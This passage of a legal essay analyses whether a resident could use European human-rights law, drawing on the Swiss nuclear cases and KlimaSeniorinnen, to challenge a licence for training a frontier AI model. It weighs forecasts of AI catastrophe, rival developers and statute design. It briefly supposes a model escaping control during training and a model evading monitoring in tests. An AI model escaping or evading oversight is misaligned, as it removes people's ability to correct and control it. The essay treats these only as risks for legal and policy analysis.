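| Rapid, 2050 | 5% | 2,100 in a million | 210 in a million |
| Rapid, 2100 | 10% | 1,400 in a million | 140 in a million |

The lowest yearly estimate for a catastrophe is 18 times the highest figure in the Mühleberg range, and the highest is 220 times that figure. Over ten years, these estimates amount to chances of roughly 1 in 560 and 1 in 46. Every figure in the third column is above the 100 in a million per year that Swiss rules later allowed for core damage at an existing reactor, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. On these estimates, an average person is in more danger from AI than a neighbour of Mühleberg was from an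 earthquake at the plant.

But the estimates cover all AI systems everywhere, while the danger test concerns only the licensed activity. If the licensed model accounted for a twentieth of the total, the lowest estimate would fall to 9 in a million per year, which is within the Mühleberg range, and the highest to 110 in a million. Nobody knows the right share. A resident would say the share is large if the model is more capable than any the developer has built before, and the developer would say its safeguards make the share small.

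### Why a higher number may still fail

The Court has never said how probable a danger must be, so a resident cannot win just by showing that the risk from AI is 18 or even 220 times higher. The Court might still regard the highest estimate in the table, 2,200 in a million per year, as far short of imminent. For a catastrophe to be more likely than not within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 6.7%, or 30 times that estimate.

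The forecasts also give little reason to think a catastrophe is near. In the rapid scenario, the average yearly risk is about the same from 2031 to 2050 as up to 2030. Experts who thought a disaster was approaching would presumably have put much more of the risk in the first few years. Their estimates look more like an ongoing hazard, similar to the risk of an earthquake at a reactor.

The resident could answer that the important moment is when people lose the ability to prevent the harm, even if the harm comes later. Druzin and colleagues warn that humanity may get only one chance to keep control of a superior intelligence. If control could be lost during a training run that starts next month, the decisive event is close even if the deaths are years away. The climate judgment gives this argument some support. The Swiss courts had said there was still time to keep warming below the critical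 limit, and the Strasbourg court was not persuaded (§ 635). According to a Verfassungsblog commentary, the judgment rejects postponing review until the chance to limit the damage has effectively gone.

This is probably the resident's best argument on imminence, but it addresses only timing, not likelihood. Someone who buys a lottery ticket on the day of the draw is still very unlikely to win.

The state would also challenge the estimates of AI risk. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the inspectorate based its Mühleberg figure on earthquake accidents at nuclear plants around the world. For Beznau II, the Federal Council had a probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers work out how individual failures could combine to cause an accident. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and AI developers have no comparable record of how often each safeguard fails. The forecasters relied on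 judgement, and a median can obscure wide disagreement. They even disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe reached the 10% threshold.

The resident could reply that the reactor figures were disputed too. The physicist who supported the Mühleberg neighbours thought the authorities had set the probability of an earthquake too low. The resident could add that if nobody can calculate how safe a model is, the developer has hardly shown that it is safe. That would be a strong argument before a judge reviewing the licence, but it would help less in getting a hearing, because under the danger test the person asking for the hearing has to establish the danger.

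### The probable event and the personal one

If the Court extended § 614 of the climate judgment to AI, a harm that was "real and highly probable" could count even if it were not strictly imminent. The forecasts of a catastrophe are far below "highly probable", with the highest at 10% by 2100. Druzin and colleagues themselves write that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is highly probable.

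Forecasters thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the general public at 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these estimates gives an overall chance of roughly 31 to 35% by 2035 and 16 to 18% by 2031.

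A lawyer could argue that 70% is "highly probable", although the Court's alternative phrase, "virtually certain", suggests a higher threshold. The bigger problem is that this danger is hardly personal. If a disaster killed 50 people chosen at random from the world's population, any one person's chance of being among them would be about 1 in 160 million. An event that did $100 billion of damage might not kill anyone. An association would face much the same problem, even if the Court let it rely on the danger to its members, because one with a million members would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of losing any of them.

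The resident would struggle to show a personal and imminent danger from either forecast, because an event large enough to threaten them personally is improbable, and the event that experts consider probable would almost certainly leave them unharmed. Older women face less of this problem with climate change, because heatwaves are both frequent and especially dangerous to them.

The resident's one good remaining argument about the numbers is that some forecasts understate the relevant danger. Paragraph 614 concerns how probable a harm is "in the absence of adequate corrective action", but some forecasters gave lower estimates because they expected warning events to make governments step in. The probability would be higher if governments did nothing more. It is unclear how much higher, but it would have to be several times higher to make a catastrophe highly probable.

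The resident would also need evidence from a source the Court trusts. In the climate case, it relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened disputed the panel's findings (§§ 429, 432). No comparable body has published a probability of AI catastrophe that governments accept. Even a well-designed survey of forecasters would not have the same authority.

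### Precaution in place of proof

Druzin and colleagues think states should act without waiting for this kind of proof. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law and part of the state's duty to protect life, so states would have to assess the dangers of AI and regulate it even though nobody can say how probable a catastrophe is.

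People challenging an AI licence would find their main support outside the European Court of Human Rights. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, said that the right to life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if no one dies. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Committee's statement, compared ignoring the causes of a threat to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights told states to take a precautionary approach where environmental damage might be serious and irreversible.

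Some of these authorities are less helpful than they first appear. The Committee expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also cite its decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, about islanders threatened by rising seas, because the Committee considered a danger ten to fifteen years away. But it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia could use that time to protect the islanders.

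Druzin and colleagues cite the Mühleberg judgment as an example of the restrictive approach they want to replace. The judgment was about when a person has a right to a court under Article 6, but they treat it as a ruling on what someone must prove before the state has a duty to protect their life. The Strasbourg Court was already less strict about that duty. As Druzin and colleagues point out, it covers dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, even before anything goes wrong.

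But in the cases they cite for this, the applicants applied to the Strasbourg court after the disaster. An explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives, and water released from a reservoir near Vladivostok had flooded the homes of Ms Kolyadenko and her neighbours. These judgments show that a state can breach its duty by failing to act in advance, but not that someone can go to court beforehand to make it act, which is what the AI resident wants to do.

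Some critics object to any duty of precaution. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. The policy analysts Castro and McLaughlin warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow innovation and economic growth. These are reasonable concerns about a rule that would ban AI until someone proved it safe. They apply less to a court hearing, because the developer can continue unless a judge finds the licence unlawful, although a long lawsuit could be costly too.

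McGinnis drew on *Laws of Fear*, a critique of the precautionary principle by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and they think AI qualifies. If so, the resident has to choose between relying on the exception and relying on forecasts. The exception seems not to apply if the forecasts are reliable enough to show that the danger is large, and the forecasts are not much use as evidence of imminence if nobody can assign a probability. A resident could try to argue both in the alternative, but a judge would notice the tension.

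The strongest version of the precautionary principle would help the resident most, because it would make the developer prove that its model was safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers have most of the relevant information. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, made a similar point in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this version lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the same court ruled on a dispute about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, and held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

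A weaker version would permit, but not require, states to act on uncertain evidence. World Trade Organization judges, for instance, have allowed governments to base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. This version would help a regulator defend its refusal of an AI licence against a developer's challenge, but it would not help a resident challenge a licence the regulator had granted.

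The Grand Chamber has also heard the precautionary argument before. In his 1997 dissent in *Balmer-Schafroth*, Judge Pettiti accused the majority of ignoring the development of the precautionary principle, and said that he and his fellow dissenters would have liked the judgment to reinforce it. The majority did not respond to the point. The principle has gained acceptance since then, and the Court relied on it in 2009 in *Tătar v. Romania*, about a gold mine that used cyanide. But that case came under Article 8 and followed an actual spill.

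If Druzin and colleagues are right about the right to life, the resident's more promising route may be Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. The Beznau neighbours failed there because the Court found the licence too remote from their safety to give them an arguable complaint under Article 2. A duty of precaution would weaken that reasoning, since the resident could complain that the state had failed to assess an uncertain danger properly, without having to show that the danger was imminent. But Article 13 requires only a remedy before a "national authority", which does not have to be a court, so even a successful argument might lead only to an independent review of the licence by a non-judicial body.

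## Whether a court could reduce the danger by ruling on an AI licence

A resident who proved that a licensed AI model put them in serious, specific and imminent danger could still lose under Article 6, because the European Court of Human Rights also required a sufficiently probable remedy in § 40 of the Mühleberg judgment. The Court never had to apply that requirement separately to a reactor, but it might have to with a frontier AI licence, because it is much less obvious that refusing one licence would make anyone safer.

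### Closing a reactor and refusing a training run

If the Federal Council had closed Mühleberg, a family in Wileroltigen would no longer have lived four or five kilometres from a running reactor. Switzerland might have bought more nuclear electricity from France, but a French reactor would have been much less dangerous to that family. Even a late closure would have helped, since a reactor runs for decades.

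A training run may last only a few months, so a court that cannot suspend the licence while it deliberates may rule after the run is over. An escaped model could also harm the resident from anywhere, so a comparable model in California or Beijing is about as dangerous to that resident as the licensed one. The state would argue that refusing the licence achieves nothing because someone else will build the same thing.

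Refusing a licence can reduce the danger to a resident even if a rival would have trained its own model anyway, because the resident then faces one dangerous model instead of two. Similarly, someone who lives between two reactors is safer when one of them closes. To defeat the remedy, the state has to show either that a refusal would increase the danger from other developers, or that one such model is enough to cause the harm, so that a second adds little to the risk.

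Whether the state can show this depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the danger is that a model will escape during training, each training run is a separate chance of disaster, and cancelling one removes that chance. If the danger is that terrorists will use a model to design a pathogen, they need only one capable model, and refusing a licence only delays them until another is available. The resident in the hypothetical case fears an escape, which makes it easier to argue that the remedy would reduce the danger.

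The state's better argument is that the danger would move elsewhere. A reactor operator cannot take its plant abroad, but an AI developer refused a licence in London could rent computers in another country and train the same model there. Its investors and customers might also go to a rival, which could then afford a larger training run. The resident would then face a model supervised by a foreign regulator, or by no one, instead of one supervised by their own regulator.

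This gives the resident a reason to ask for conditions on the licence instead of a refusal. Tighter security or a pause for testing halfway through training would make the licensed model safer without giving the developer much reason to leave. A modest condition may therefore have a more certain effect than a refusal, whereas in the Swiss cases closing the plant was the remedy most certain to work.

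### How far behind the rivals are

In the spring of 2026, the leading American developers had similarly capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one index, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The margins of error were much wider than these differences. Stopping any one of the four companies would have left three others with models about as capable.

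Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean open models are catching up.

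These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

The followers also depend partly on the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models relies on capabilities extracted from American ones. Developers can extract them by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the leader never trains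 its next model, nobody can copy it, so a refusal might slow the followers too.

But a court cannot count on that. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the United States has three leading frontier developers while China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. With so many competitors, it is hard to predict who would replace a developer that lost its licence, or how soon. On the figures above, refusing one leading developer a licence would keep a new capability from terrorists for perhaps three to ten months, or less if another leading developer released a similar model sooner. The delay might help if governments used it to prepare, but a judge would have to guess whether they would.

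A licence to release a model's weights is different, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. A ruling before the release might prevent those downloads, which no later ruling could undo.

### When other states add to the danger

Switzerland made a similar argument about climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, since its emissions are only a small part of the world's. The Court rejected the argument when deciding what the state's duties were, holding that a state should not evade its own responsibility by pointing to other states (§ 442). A state can be held responsible if reasonable measures it failed to take could have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even without proof that the harm would not have happened but for that failure (§ 444).

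Part of that reasoning is specific to climate change, because the Court relied on the Paris Agreement and other treaties in which states accepted a share of the responsibility for limiting it. No treaty assigns states a share of the responsibility for reducing AI risk. But the Court also relied on the general international rule that each state is responsible for its own conduct, and it had already used the "real prospect" test in cases unrelated to the climate. A European state that licensed a reckless training run would therefore have a poor defence under Article 2 if it argued only that a Chinese company would have done the same.

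The four women who applied as individuals faced a much stricter test under Article 6, because the Court required that the measures they sought have sufficiently certain effects on them personally (§ 624). A person may therefore have to prove more about a measure's effect to get a hearing than to show that the state should have taken the measure, a result that is difficult to justify.

§ 624 is the closer precedent for the AI resident, because the resident is also an individual asking for access to a court. The resident's facts are somewhat better, though, because refusing a licence prevents a particular training run and any escape from it, whereas nobody can trace a heatwave to Swiss emissions. The resident should therefore describe the danger as the escape of this one model.

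If the resident complains about the danger from AI in general, refusing one licence does little to reduce it. They could complain about a single model instead, and refusing its licence would plainly reduce that danger, but the danger is smaller than that from AI in general and even harder to call imminent. The neighbours of a reactor did not have this problem, because nearly all the nuclear danger they faced came from one plant.

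Paragraph 613 of the climate judgment should help a resident who complains about one model's escape, at least on the remedy, but it would do little for someone who fears misuse. In that paragraph, the Court treated disputes over the permit for a harmful operation as often directly decisive, and a training run that needs a licence fits that description. But the Court gave *Zander* as its example, and a second refuse dump in another part of Sweden would not have polluted the same wells, so the Court had no reason to consider a harm that could reach the applicant from somewhere else.

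### Three arguments against a licence

A court might also refuse to hear the resident on the ground that the dispute is about policy. Under Judge Foighel's distinction between a political choice and compliance with the law, whether that objection applies depends on what the resident argues.

A resident's argument that nobody should build frontier AI will almost certainly fail if parliament has passed a law under which developers can get licences, because Article 6 does not let people use a court to override a statute. The one exception is that Article 6 may apply where national law lets people challenge a statute directly before a constitutional court (*KlimaSeniorinnen*, § 609). This would not help in the United Kingdom or Switzerland, whose courts cannot strike down a national statute.

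The outcome is harder to predict if the resident argues that the regulator set its risk threshold too high. Suppose the statute tells the regulator to refuse a licence when necessary to protect life, and the regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of a model. Foighel regarded the grant of a licence "within the framework of the law" as political, so on his view the choice between two lawful thresholds would be political too. The resident would have to make the legal argument that no reasonable reading of the statute allows a 1 in 10,000 risk.

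If the threshold is in a general regulation, the Court might treat the claim as a request for new rules, and in 2024 it placed requests for "legislative and regulatory action" outside Article 6 (§ 615). If the regulator set the threshold for this licence alone, the claim looks more like the objections at Mühleberg. Even then, the resident would probably lose on the merits, because national judges usually defer to regulators about acceptable risk and the Strasbourg Court gives special weight to national policy-makers where reasonable people disagree (§ 449).

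The resident's strongest argument is that the regulator ignored a condition in the statute. For example, the law might require an independent body to test the developer's latest model before the regulator grants a licence, but the regulator accepted the developer's own tests instead. A judge can decide this without deciding whether frontier AI is a good idea. The Court said in 2024 that a claim about carrying out existing law cannot automatically count as an actio popularis or a political issue (§ 634). If a national court agreed to hear the case, it might well annul the licence.

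But this is only a reply to the objection that the case is political, and the resident must still pass the danger test. A court can then order the missing test of the model, but if the model passes, the resident is no safer than before.

A resident who makes all three arguments together now risks less than the Beznau II residents did in 2000, when their remarks about nuclear power in general counted against them. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court called the association's action "hybrid" (§ 633), set aside the requests for new legislation and examined the rest. Still, a resident gains little by including an argument that the Court will set aside.

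### What a licensing statute could say

Parliament could avoid much of this difficulty when it writes the law, because Article 6 protects rights that national law recognises. In the Beznau II case, the European Court of Human Rights found that Swiss law gave the residents little say over the licence beyond a right to object.

A statute could instead allow any resident, or any recognised AI safety association, to ask a court to review a licence. The main benefit would be that a national court would hear the case, so nobody would need to go to Strasbourg. If the national courts turned people away despite the statute, an association would probably have a stronger complaint under Article 6 than an individual. The Court has accepted that a strict reading of Article 6 would exclude associations that defend a public interest, but it has rejected that reading for environmental groups because of their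 role in civil society (*KlimaSeniorinnen*, § 602). An AI safety association could ask for the same treatment. An individual might still have to pass the danger test, because permission to sue does not in itself give someone a personal right to protection.

A duty to consult people before granting a licence would solve the remedy problem more neatly. If the Court treated a right to be consulted about AI as a civil right, as it can for environmental decisions (§ 610), a resident whom the regulator had failed to consult would have suffered a definite loss, which a court could remedy by ordering a consultation. The remedy would not depend on how likely a catastrophe was or what a rival in China was doing. But the statute would have to give people a right to be heard, because a general instruction to "consult the public" might not give any individual a right. The resident would also win only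 a consultation, after which the regulator could grant the same licence again.

Published risk criteria would turn some arguments about policy into arguments about law. If a rule bars the regulator from licensing further training by a developer whose last model evaded monitoring in more than 1% of tests, a judge can check the test results. A rule that limits the probability of catastrophe to 1 in a million would be much less useful, because nobody can calculate that probability reliably. Criteria can also help a developer whose model meets them, because a resident who thinks the threshold is too lax is again arguing about policy. The government can relax the criteria later, as Switzerland changed its radiation rules during the dispute over Beznau.

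A clause excluding appeals would weaken the resident's case but not make it hopeless. The old Swiss Act contained such a clause, and the Court still found that the Act gave the residents a right to protection. If they had passed the danger test, the lack of a court would have been their main complaint. In 2024 the Court accepted that a state may limit access to courts to keep judges out of the legislature's work, but not so far that it impairs "the very essence of the right" (§§ 631-638). The clause would do the most harm to people who fail the danger test, because they could rely on neither Article 6 nor a national court.

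The five judges who dissented in 2000 cited a stronger principle from European Union law. In *Johnston* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice held that a British minister's certificate about national security could not stop a policewoman from having a court decide her sex discrimination claim. A government might well want to issue similar certificates for AI licences, since the most capable models have military uses. But challengers could not rely on EU law against a Swiss licence or, since Brexit, against a licence for a training run in England.

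The statute's rules for the period before judgment may matter more than any of these clauses. If the licence stays in force during the case, the developer can finish training before the judge has read the expert reports. Automatic suspension would prevent this, but it would also let anyone delay a developer for months by filing a weak claim. A reasonable compromise would let the court suspend the licence quickly when the claimant has a serious argument that the regulator broke the law.

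### Whether the Aarhus Convention covers AI

The Aarhus Convention already gives environmental groups many of the rights that an AI statute would have to create. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are both parties. Article 9 lets groups that promote environmental protection and meet the conditions of national law challenge permits for listed activities, including nuclear power stations. They can also challenge permits for other projects that the state has decided may significantly affect the environment.

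The list does not include training an AI model, but it does include power plants and other installations that burn fuel with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more, so a data centre's gas turbines could qualify if they are large enough. An environmental group could then go to court over the turbines and perhaps delay the training run. The judge would hear about air pollution, not about whether the developer could control its model. Similarly, the plaintiffs in *Duke Power* got into an American court because of warm lake water.

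Article 9 also covers breaches of national law "relating to its environment", and the committee that supervises the treaty has read those words broadly. If an AI statute required the regulator to prevent serious harm to the environment as well as to people, a group could argue that the treaty covers a breach of that provision. The argument is reasonable for a model that might help someone release a pathogen harmful to wildlife or crops, but weak for most other AI dangers. An association devoted only to AI safety also might not count as an environmental group.

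### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. If four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

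Even then it would give the resident little. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but only "to the extent remedies are required by" their international obligations. A European state's main obligations of that kind come from the European Convention on Human Rights, so the resident would again have to rely on Articles 6 and 13 and meet the same danger test. Article 14 also requires states to give people an effective way to complain to "competent authorities", but these need not be courts.

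The treaty's scope is a further obstacle. Under Article 3, it generally does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A resident could argue that this exception covers a training run from which a model might escape, but the state would answer that training is ordinary development. States can also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to them through its AI Act when they sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union, but its declaration does not mention training. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies, but it has not ratified the treaty.
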